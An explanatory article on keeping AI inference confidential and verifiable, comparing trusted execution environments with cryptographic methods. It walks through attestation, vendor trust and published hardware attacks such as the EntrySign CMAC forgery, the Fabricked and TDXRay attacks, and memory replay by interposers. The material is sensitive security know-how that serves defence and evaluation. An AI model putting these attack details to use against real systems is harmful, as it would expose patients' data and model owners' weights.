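# Hardware trust and cryptographic trust for protecting AI computation

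## What needs protecting, and from whom

Most organisations that use large AI models run them on someone else's computers. Protecting AI computation means keeping the customer's data and the model secret from whoever runs those computers, and letting the customer confirm that the intended computation took place. Hardware methods use a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so they depend on the company that made the processor and on the physical security of the place where it is kept. Cryptographic methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a feasible time, on correct software and, in some cases, on several parties not pooling what they know.

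Suppose a hospital wants a summary of a patient's history before an appointment. Its software puts several years of records into a prompt and sends the prompt to a language model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's answers. The company that owns the model runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider (the operator). The hospital wants nobody else to read the prompt, the model's owner wants nobody else to copy the weights, and both want to be sure that the right model ran.

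Hospitals already send such prompts. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine system that inserts a patient's record into a model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. In the first three months after launch, its 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. An earlier Stanford tool, SecureGPT, offers staff 18 models from five developers inside the organisation's own cloud infrastructure.

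### What each party wants

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, assigns the same roles in inference, the running of a trained model. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture without trusting anyone else involved. The data owner wants the same for the inputs and outputs, since a summary of a medical record is about as sensitive as the record. The service provider wants to assure both owners that it has no access to the model or the data.

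A secrecy requirement must also specify who may not read the data. A hospital might accept that the model's owner sees the prompt, under a contract, and worry only about the cloud provider. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition in which only the client can read the prompt and the answer, which excludes the model's owner as well.

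Customers have a reason to worry about whether a provider is running the right model, because large models cost more to run than small ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for the practice of covertly serving a different model from the one the provider bills for. The substitute might have 70 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, or it might be a quantized copy, with the weights rounded to fewer bits.

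Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for model substitution among shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and audited three in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. Fingerprints are probabilistic, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and do not prove which model an endpoint used. Individuals without a verifiable identity run most of the services in this market, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how a large cloud provider would behave. Still, every customer, including the hospital, receives text that does not identify the model that produced it.

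A provider could also cheat on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this partial substitution, notes that no single response reveals it, and proposes a statistical audit over 200 requests. The audit has to allow for legitimate providers configuring the same model in different ways. It may well catch a dishonest provider, but the hospital cannot use it to determine which model wrote a particular patient's summary.

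### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Data can be at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) or in use (being processed). Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. The hospital's prompt leaves the building encrypted, and the weights can be stored encrypted on a disk, but the server must decrypt both for ordinary computation. A language model multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by its weights, and an ordinary cipher doesn't preserve the arithmetic relations between the numbers it encrypts, so multiplying two encrypted values gives a meaningless result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full access to the decrypted prompt and weights as a requirement of inference because, in their view, techniques for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for the scale of inference.

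Once the prompt and the weights are decrypted for processing, they are readable in the memory of the machine and of its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The operating system can read the machine's memory, as can the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several customers) and any administrator or intruder with enough privileges. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, outside hackers or insiders commit many data breaches while data is being processed.

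### Confidentiality, integrity and two kinds of adversary

Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot view data, and integrity means that they cannot alter it, or at least cannot do so undetected. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group for hardware protection, extends integrity to code, so that unauthorised parties cannot change the program either. The paper's list of possible unauthorised parties includes other applications on the machine, the operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

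For the hospital, integrity means that the answer really is the output of the advertised model on the prompt it sent. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, a system for proving which model ran, makes this exact. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights W. Later it returns an answer y′ to a prompt x, together with some evidence. Write f(W, x) for the answer that the committed model gives. The system has integrity if, for every provider with feasible computing power,

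Pr[ y′ ≠ f(W, x) and the check accepts ] ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of λ. A wrong answer can still be accepted by luck, but at realistic key lengths the chance is too small to matter.

Integrity in this sense does not cover whether the answer is medically sound. Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary in ChatEHR, and even a perfect guarantee that the right model ran would not prevent any of these errors.

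How much protection the hospital needs depends on what the adversary might do. An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. For example, an administrator might run the agreed software faithfully but copy prompts out of memory. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by swapping the model or making up the answer.

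Integrity is a problem only if the operator might depart from the protocol, because an operator that follows it runs the right model by definition. A security proof that covers only honest-but-curious adversaries, who follow the protocol, therefore assumes what the hospital and the model's owner want to confirm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a much more hostile threat model, in which the attacker may control every machine and network outside the protected area and each party treats the others as potential attackers.

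### What a guarantee rests on

All such guarantees can be stated in the form **"property P holds against adversary A, provided that S is true."** For example, encrypting the hospital's network connection keeps the prompt secret (P) from anyone who records the traffic (A), provided that the cipher is infeasible to break and the hospital has the server's genuine key (S). A claim that omits any of the three parts is impossible to assess.

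Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the standard form of a security definition, in which a scheme is secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. The definition limits the adversary's abilities but assumes nothing about how it will use them, because nobody can foresee every strategy. They add that designers must state any unproven assumption precisely, so that others can study it and perhaps refute it.

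They also give an example of how a correct proof can fail in practice. Designers put provably secure encryption schemes on smart cards, and attackers recovered the keys by measuring the cards' power consumption. The proof covered only an adversary who sees encrypted messages, so A in the notation above was too weak.

S usually contains one or more trust assumptions, which are things that must be true for a security guarantee to hold but that the protected party cannot check for itself. The hospital can verify a digital signature on its own computer, but not that a chip maker has kept its signing keys safe or that two companies are not secretly exchanging data. Most modern cryptographic schemes also have no unconditional proof of security, because such a proof would require settling open questions about which problems are hard to compute.

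When two schemes are equally efficient and one's assumption implies the other's, Katz and Lindell recommend the scheme that needs only the weaker assumption. If neither assumption implies the other, they recommend the scheme whose assumption is simpler or better studied. The second case applies to hardware and cryptography, because the hardness of a mathematical problem does not imply the honesty of a chip maker, or vice versa. Their adversary models also differ. Cryptographers typically bound the adversary's computing power, while the Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make an attack no longer "economically or logically viable" and concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the economics differently.

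The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must be sound for a guarantee to hold. The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, likewise includes hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" here means that a component's failure can break the guarantee, not that the component is especially reliable. Every additional component is another place for a flaw, so the size of the base matters. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* contrasts a protected virtual machine, whose base includes an entire operating system and its applications, with cryptographic computation, whose base is typically the client software that encrypts the data, sometimes with further assumptions about the servers. The hospital's own computer belongs to the base in either case, because an intruder there could read the prompt as a doctor types it, without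 attacking the cloud.

### Four methods and the goals they serve

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. The chip can also sign a statement about which code it loaded, which is called attestation. The hospital and the model's owner can use this statement to check the program before they release any secrets to it. A TEE can thus serve all three goals, which are to keep the prompt secret, keep the weights secret and run the right model. The industry calls running programs this way confidential computing.

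**Homomorphic encryption (HE)** lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The hospital sends an encrypted prompt and the server returns an encrypted answer. Only the hospital holds the key, so the prompt stays secret. The server usually works with readable weights, so HE does not hide them from the cloud operator. HE alone also does not guarantee that the server applied the right model.

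Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. The hospital can contribute the prompt and the model's owner the weights, and both stay secret. Protocols built for malicious parties also guarantee that the agreed computation took place. However, the owner can still enter the weights of a cheaper model at the start, so the model's identity must be checked separately.

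A **zero-knowledge proof** is a short proof that a computation was done correctly. It reveals nothing else to whoever checks it. The hospital can use one to check that its answer came from the right model without seeing the weights. The proof does not hide the prompt from the machine that produces it. Wang states that the provider in *NanoZK* sees the prompt unencrypted, as with any standard cloud service.

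### How a language model produces an answer

The overhead of each method depends on how a language model processes a request. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step to account for all earlier tokens. The cache is derived from the prompt, so it needs the same protection.

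Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured several models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B, and found that arithmetic speed limits prefill while memory speed limits decode. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, prefill applies each weight to all 8,000. For a single request, each decode step applies it to only one token, yet the processor still has to load all the weights and the cache from memory, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes, so a GPU that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 8 milliseconds per token to load the weights alone. Providers reduce the loading per token by serving many users in one batch, so that each load of the weights serves all of them. Batching does not reduce the loading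 of caches, because every request has its own, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Whether prefill or decode takes longer depends on the request. Prefill must finish before the first token appears, and the speed of decode determines how quickly the rest follow. Wang and colleagues found that, with answers fixed at 128 tokens, prefill took longer than decode on a 7-billion-parameter model once prompts reached about 2,000 tokens. A hospital that sends years of records and asks for a short summary could easily exceed that length.

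When a model summarizes a long record, protection can slow either the prefill, in which the model processes the record, or the generation of the summary. A method that makes every multiplication slower adds a lot of time to the prefill. A method that adds a fixed delay to each step, such as a round of messages between servers, repeats that delay for every token of the summary. A time measured for a single pass through the model therefore covers, at most, the first token.

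## How a trusted execution environment works, and what it asks of the vendor and the chip

A trusted execution environment slows a language model very little, because the processor does its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software. Since the numbers are unencrypted, the hospital has to rely on a chip it has never seen to keep the operator from accessing them.

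### Encrypted memory and a readable processor

A server's processor and main memory are separate components connected by wires called the memory bus. In a TEE, a unit inside the processor encrypts data before it goes to memory and decrypts it when it returns. As *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* explains, the processor's cores can then compute on readable data at normal speed, while an administrator who inspects the memory sees only ciphertext.

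Cloud providers mostly offer TEEs as confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A confidential one runs entirely inside a TEE, and existing programs can run in it unchanged. The two main designs for server processors are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In both, the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary encryption key (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

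Encryption alone does not keep the hypervisor out, because the hypervisor still manages the machine's memory. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) describes a trade-off behind this weakness, between the strength of memory protection and the amount of memory protected. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, originally checked memory for both integrity and freshness, so the processor could detect altered data and old copies that had been put back. These checks severely limited how much memory a protected program could use. TDX, SEV-SNP and later versions of SGX support much larger memories, but none of them guarantees freshness. Of these, only TDX has an integrity check, a 28-bit code that it stores in the same memory as the data.

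The newer designs also encrypt deterministically. The ciphertext c = E_k(a, m) depends only on the key k, the memory address a and the value m, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can keep reading c can therefore tell when a value changes and when an old value returns, without decrypting anything. Wilke extracted secret keys from programs under SEV-SNP by watching for such patterns.

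The chips therefore combine encryption with access rules. SEV-SNP prevents the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's memory, and TDX prevents it from reading the memory as well. The processor enforces these rules against software, but they do not stop a device wired to the memory bus.

### Measuring the code and signing the result

Encrypted memory would not protect the hospital's prompts if the program inside it forwarded them to the operator, so the hospital also needs evidence of which code the machine loaded. The chip produces this evidence with a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

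Suppose the machine loads components c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, such as firmware, an operating system and the program that runs the model. Starting from a fixed value M₀, the chip computes

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The final value Mₙ, the measurement, depends on every component and on the order of loading. Software can extend this record but cannot rewind it, so a malicious component cannot remove its own trace after it has loaded.

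Anyone can copy a measurement, so the chip must sign it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a client should believe the signature. During manufacture, the vendor fuses a unique secret key into the chip. This key certifies an attestation key, which the chip uses to sign its attestations. A chain of certificates links the chip's key to the vendor's root certificate, which the client already holds, so the client can check that the signature came from one of the vendor's chips.

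Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a chain of five certificates. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate and continues through certificates for the chip model, the provisioning authority, the individual GPU, and the GPU's attestation key. The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key.

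For the hospital, the whole exchange goes as follows:

1. The hospital's software sends the confidential virtual machine a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE, one public and one private. It asks the chip for an attestation that covers the measurement, the firmware version, the nonce and the new public key.
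3. The chip signs the attestation, and the virtual machine returns it with the vendor's certificates.
4. The hospital's software checks the attestation.
5. If every check passes, the software encrypts the prompt with the public key from the attestation and sends it.

The check in step 4 is a conjunction:

accept ⇔ certificates valid ∧ signature valid ∧ nonce correct ∧ M = M* ∧ v ≥ v_min.

Here M* is the measurement of the program the hospital expects, v is the firmware version in the attestation, and v_min is the oldest version the hospital accepts. The model's owner makes the same check before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

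### Bringing a GPU into the protected area

A GPU is a separate device, and a confidential virtual machine blocks outside devices from its memory by default. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

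*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes how the GPU joins the trusted execution environment. The GPU starts up only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, then performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU. This gives them a shared key that stays secret even if the operator records every message between them. Next, the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation and compares its measurements with reference values. Programs can use the GPU only after this check succeeds.

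The prompt reaches the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the operator can read. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the hospital's prompt, re-encrypts it with a key it shares with the GPU, and places the ciphertext in the buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that exposes any alteration, and both sides count messages so that the GPU rejects replayed ones.

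The prompt is therefore readable inside two chips, usually from two vendors, and the hospital depends on both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the main processor only forwards ciphertext and the accelerator decrypts it. The hospital would then not have to depend on the processor's vendor, but NVIDIA's mode also needs the processor's TEE.

Confidential mode also closes the routes an administrator normally uses to inspect a GPU. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading every position in the H100's 16-megabyte control area, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 positions do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company why they remain open.

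The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper and Blackwell GPUs restrict access to this memory but do not encrypt it, so the weights are stored there in readable form. They leave it unencrypted for speed, because encryption would add work every time the GPU loads the weights.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that HBM encryption arrived with the B100, a Blackwell GPU, but no cloud provider offered that chip in confidential mode at the time, so the claim did not come from a test. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) mention encrypted traffic to external memory for another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, but not for the B200. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but the encrypted boundaries they list and measure on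 the B200 are all connections between chips. It is safer to assume that HBM on the B200 is unencrypted.

Gu and colleagues note that an attacker would have to open the package to read HBM directly, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA does not claim that its GPUs can withstand physical attacks that sophisticated. Traffic between GPUs is easier to reach, and Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell encrypts it but Hopper does not. The hospital's model fits on one GPU, so this difference matters only for larger models.

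### The guarantee and its four conditions

The guarantee can now take the form that the previous section set out. An operator who controls all the other software on the machine can neither read the prompt and the weights nor run a different program unnoticed, provided that:

1. the vendor is honest, keeps its signing keys safe, and is under no compulsion to misuse them;
2. the chip and its firmware are sound;
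3. nobody tampers with the board on which the chip sits;
4. the attested code is the right code, and the client checks the attestation before sending any secret.

The guarantee depends on all four, and they are not independent. If an unsound chip signs a false attestation, even a careful client will accept the wrong code.

Tampering with the board is a practical attack. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestations on Intel's TDX with a small circuit board that discards writes to memory. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a client can also verify a genuine server but encrypt its data to another machine.

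### What a vendor could do with its keys

Gloria Z thinks the hardest part of a TEE to accept is where the chips' keys come from. Anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key, can in principle produce valid attestations for any measurement without having the chip.

Suppose an insider at the vendor wants the hospital's prompts. The insider generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop and has the vendor's certificate authority certify it as the attestation key of a new chip. When the hospital's software sends its nonce, the laptop returns an attestation with the expected measurement M*, the latest firmware version and a public key the insider chose. The attestation passes every part of the hospital's check, so the hospital encrypts the prompt to the insider. The insider can then pass the prompt on to a real server and return a normal answer so that the hospital doesn't notice.

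The vendor also signs firmware. NVIDIA's start-up check blocks firmware that an operator has modified, but it would accept a malicious version that NVIDIA itself had signed. That version would have a different measurement, but the reference measurements come from an NVIDIA service, as Gu and colleagues describe, and another NVIDIA service reports whether a certificate is still valid. A cautious client could keep its own list of accepted versions and notice a new one, but it would have trouble telling a back door from a routine update because NVIDIA does not publish the firmware's source code.

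Even if the vendor is honest, a thief with the certificate authority's private key could forge attestations, or a government could order the company to sign false ones. Gloria Z thinks secret back doors and vendor collusion become plausible when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. This argument rests on incentives rather than on any known case.

A forged attestation is of little use, though, to someone who does not receive the hospital's traffic, which goes to the cloud operator. A corrupt chip vendor would therefore need the operator's help, control of the network between the hospital and the operator, or the help of a government with power over both companies. In practice, the hospital assumes that the vendor and the operator do not work together against it.

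This separation disappears when one company both designs the hardware and runs the cloud. Amazon designed the Nitro system that its cloud runs on, so a customer who uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, relies on Amazon to block its own access to the enclave. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* adds that Nitro Enclaves are mostly software and do not encrypt memory.

One remedy, which Gloria Z suggests, is to spread the trust by requiring keys from several parties. This works well for integrity, because a forger would have to corrupt every signer. It does less for secrecy, because if the prompt is readable on chips from two vendors, either chip could leak it, and adding another vendor increases the risk.

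### Why outsiders can hardly audit a finished chip

With open-source software, a user can compile the published code and compare the hash of the result with the attested measurement. If the build is reproducible, the two match. No comparable test exists for a chip. The measurement covers only the code that the chip loaded, not the chip's circuits, including those that compute the measurement.

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with TEEs, because users cannot inspect a chip's design, supply chain or manufacture. Letting an auditor into the factory would help only users who trust the auditor.

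The work of Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, gives an idea of how much skilled outsiders can learn about a GPU's security. They investigated whether data travelling between the processor and an H100 stays protected. NVIDIA had published overviews and part of its source code, but had not explained what the GPU's security components do. The team had to work this out from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, and messages they intercepted between the driver and the GPU.

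They found several weaknesses. For example, in the channel through which the driver controls the GPU, NVIDIA encrypts the commands but leaves most of their metadata readable. An operator could follow the progress of commands and, by changing the metadata, might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The team could not tell whether the data path was secure for CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs submit their computations to the GPU, because the relevant code is closed. This path matters most to the hospital because a language model's arithmetic goes through CUDA. These findings all concern firmware and messages, which are much easier to examine than transistors.

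OpenTitan and Caliptra publish open designs for security components, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Anyone can check an open design for mistakes and back doors, but this does not show that the factory built the circuit as designed. Another idea is to use a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's key from tiny random variations in its manufacture, so that the vendor never has to generate the key and fuse it in.

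### Whether users already trust the vendor

Defenders of TEEs reasonably reply that the hospital's doctors already read patient records on computers with processors from Intel, AMD or Apple. A chip maker that wanted to spy on patients could put a back door in those processors without needing a TEE. Cryptographic methods don't avoid the problem, because the computer that encrypts the prompt also has a processor. Gloria Z makes the related point that even generating an ordinary cryptographic key requires sound hardware. On this view, a TEE means the hospital no longer has to trust the operator, and it adds no new party to trust if the same vendor makes the chips at both ends.

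This is largely convincing for a hospital that buys from the same few vendors anyway. But attestation gives a vendor a new way to fail, because the vendor holds a signing key that could be used to expose customers' data. The maker of an ordinary processor has no such key. To spy on customers, it would have to build a back door into the chips in advance and hope that nobody found it. A vendor that provides attestation would only need to issue one fraudulent certificate, which leaves no mark on any chip. Even a company that is trustworthy as a designer of processors could lose its signing key.

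The reply fails when the parties are rival states. Gloria Z writes about a possible treaty on dangerous AI, under which each state would want to confirm what the other's data centres are running. If a data centre in state B uses chips from a company in state A, A's government could order the company to build in a back door that exposes B's prompts and weights. If the chips come from a company in B, B's government could order it to certify false attestations to A. A state that already keeps its rival's chips out of sensitive systems has no existing trust in the rival's vendors to build on. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

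The hospital and its cloud provider are in a much easier position because they usually share a legal system and neither can give the chip maker orders.

### Breaks by software alone

An honest vendor can still make mistakes. The following three cases required only the control over a machine's software that every cloud operator has, not physical access to the machine.

The first concerns microcode, a layer of firmware that translates a processor's instructions into smaller hardware operations. AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode patches that AMD has signed. Researchers at Google found a flaw, now known as EntrySign, that let them bypass this check. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) relays their explanation. To check a signature, the processor first condenses the patch into a short value. AMD used CMAC for this step when it should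 have used a hash function. CMAC is designed for parties who share a secret key K and offers no protection against someone who knows K.

CMAC splits a message into blocks m₁, m₂, … and updates an internal state with a cipher E:

sᵢ = E_K(sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ),

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, so that combining with the same string twice cancels out. (The last block gets an extra adjustment that does not affect the argument.) Suppose an attacker has replaced the blocks before position i with malicious ones, which changes the state from sᵢ₋₁ to s′ᵢ₋₁. Anyone who knows K can compute both states and choose the next block as

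m′ᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ s′ᵢ₋₁.

The cipher's input is then s′ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ m′ᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ, the same as in the genuine message, so the two states agree after this block. If the remaining blocks are also the same, the final value matches, and the one correcting block has hidden all the attacker's earlier changes.

Every processor that performs the check needs the same K, so a leak from one chip would have compromised all of them. But K was already public. The researchers found that a processor from AMD's first Zen generation used an example key printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD had kept using it until at least the fourth generation. They then forged patches that the processors accepted. One of these made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4, which would make any secret key generated from it insecure. AMD confirmed in its security bulletin that an attacker with administrator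 rights could break the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine under SEV-SNP.

A series of attacks in 2026 exploited the Infinity Fabric, the internal network of AMD's chips. SEV-SNP relies on a table that records which virtual machine owns each block of memory. A security co-processor, which sends its reads and writes over the Infinity Fabric, sets up this table when the machine starts. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that interferes with the fabric's routing during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and could forge attestations.

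*Mior* (2026) describes a variant that redirects the co-processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The co-processor's checks pass, but the real table is never set up. The attacker can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. Another attack, Staleus, makes the co-processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* notes that Intel's TDX does not base its security on a separate co-processor like this, so these results do not carry over directly to Intel.

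Researchers have found problems with Intel's TDX too. In 2026, they published TDXRay, a tool that traces which memory locations a confidential virtual machine uses. They applied it to the tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. The locations it visits depend on the text, so the researchers could use them to reconstruct users' prompts word for word without breaking any encryption. An attack that infers secrets from such traces of a computation is called a side-channel attack.

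A vendor may not regard a side channel as a flaw it has to fix. *TDXRay*, AMD's bulletin on the research, classes all the techniques as known behaviour outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. It advises software developers to write constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. A model's owner could rewrite a tokenizer in this way, but Wilke considers it infeasible to rewrite all the software in a virtual machine. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* puts the overhead of hiding memory accesses between almost nothing and a factor of ten, depending on the program. The condition that the chip is sound therefore has to cover even leaks that the vendor leaves to software developers to prevent.

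### Patching and certifying again

EntrySign shows how long a repair can take. The dates come from Solar Designer and from AMD's bulletin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives its customers a fix under embargo |
| 3 February 2025 | Google and AMD disclose the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and its tools |
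| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds its newest generation, Zen 5, to the affected products, with a fix for Zen 5 servers planned for that month |

According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating-system update cannot fully repair this flaw. The server's manufacturer has to supply new start-up firmware, and the cloud provider has to install it and restart the machine. The processor's attestations then show a higher version number, and AMD's bulletin lists the minimum number for the affected chips that support SEV-SNP attestation.

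Finally, customers have to raise v_min in their own checks. Most software patches protect whoever installs them, but this one protects customers from the operator who installs it. A malicious operator can keep the old firmware, so the hospital is safe only once its software rejects machines that still run it. Raising v_min too early locks the hospital out of honest operators' servers that don't have the update yet, but if it waits too long, it keeps sending prompts to machines that anyone with the published tools can break.

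Researchers and vendors try to shorten this period by keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready. For StackWarp, an attack on SEV-SNP published in January 2026, AMD told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025, which gave operators half a year to install them. Fixes can also be incomplete. *SKYFALL*, disclosed in November 2026, extracts data from SEV-SNP virtual machines partly through gaps in AMD's defences against an earlier family of attacks.

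Keeping a flaw secret before disclosure does not protect against people who find it themselves and tell nobody. The faulty signature check went back to the first Zen generation, so the exposure began years before Google's report. A patch cannot recall prompts or weights that someone has already copied, or replace keys that the vendor has fused into the silicon. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted an SGX root key from an Intel chip, and no update can repair the affected chips. The chip was a low-power consumer model, and nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

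The computer scientist Raluca Ada Popa argues in *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* that the exposure before a patch is less serious than it sounds. Cloud providers usually patch quickly, and in the meantime their ordinary defences still stand. An outsider would have to break into the cloud (event B) and then exploit the flaw in the chip (event F), and both are difficult. The probability of success is

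Pr[B and F] = Pr[B] × Pr[F | B],

which is small if either factor is small. Popa knew of no such double attack on a leading public cloud at the time of writing.

This argument is sound for outsiders, but it does not cover the operator, for whom Pr[B] = 1. With an attack as reliable as Fabricked, the second factor is also close to 1. Popa accepts this and tells readers to assume that the cloud provider is well-intentioned and follows good security practice. So until the patch is in place, the hospital trusts the cloud provider much as it would without a TEE. The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence about operators than about outsiders, because an operator can read a customer's memory without leaving any trace the customer can see.

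A hospital that has a contract with its cloud provider might reasonably accept this for a few weeks. The model's owner has more to lose, since an attacker needs to copy the weights only once. If the owner installs the model on a customer's premises, there may be no cloud provider's defences to protect it, a limit that Popa also acknowledges.

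## The assumption that nobody touches the machine

An operator who can open the server's case can also install an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It can observe or alter everything that passes between the memory and the processor. The processor's access rules do not stop it, so only encryption protects the hospital's prompt, and chip makers weakened that encryption so that it would work at the size and speed of a server.

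### Why large memories got weaker encryption

A stronger design encrypts each value m under a key k together with its address a and a counter n, which goes up with every write to that address:

c = E_k(a, n, m).

The ciphertext c then changes even when the value stays the same. An old ciphertext no longer decrypts correctly, because its counter is out of date. Intel's SGX for personal computers varied its encryption this way on every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel has discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons.

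The counters are hard to store. If a processor keeps an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte line of memory, the counters for one terabyte take up about 128 gigabytes, far too much to keep inside the processor. They have to go into the same memory that the attacker can reach, so they need protection too. The usual solution is a tree of counters, in which each level protects the one below it and the top level is small enough to fit on the chip. If each line of counters covers eight lines below it, N lines of memory need about log₈ N levels, which is 7 or 8 for 256 megabytes and 11 or 12 for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor reads one line from every level before it can rely on a single value.

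According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, the move to server chips raised the amount of memory that SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel dropped the counter to reach that size, and AMD's SEV-SNP has none either. Encryption on both is therefore deterministic, c = E_k(a, m), and lacks freshness.

Four events at a single address show both weaknesses. Suppose the address holds a setting that allows outside access (1) or forbids it (0).

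| Event | Memory holds |
|---|---|
| 1. The processor writes 0 | c₀ |
| 2. The processor writes 1 | c₁ |
| 3. The processor writes 0 again | c₀ |
| 4. An attacker puts the old ciphertext back, and the processor reads it | c₁ |

Someone who only watches learns from event 3 that the setting has returned to its first value. If they also know that every server starts with access forbidden, they can infer that c₀ means 0 and c₁ means 1, and can read this setting from then on without the key. An attacker who can restore old data can also change the setting. At event 4, the processor decrypts the restored c₁ to 1 and allows outside access, although the last value it wrote was 0.

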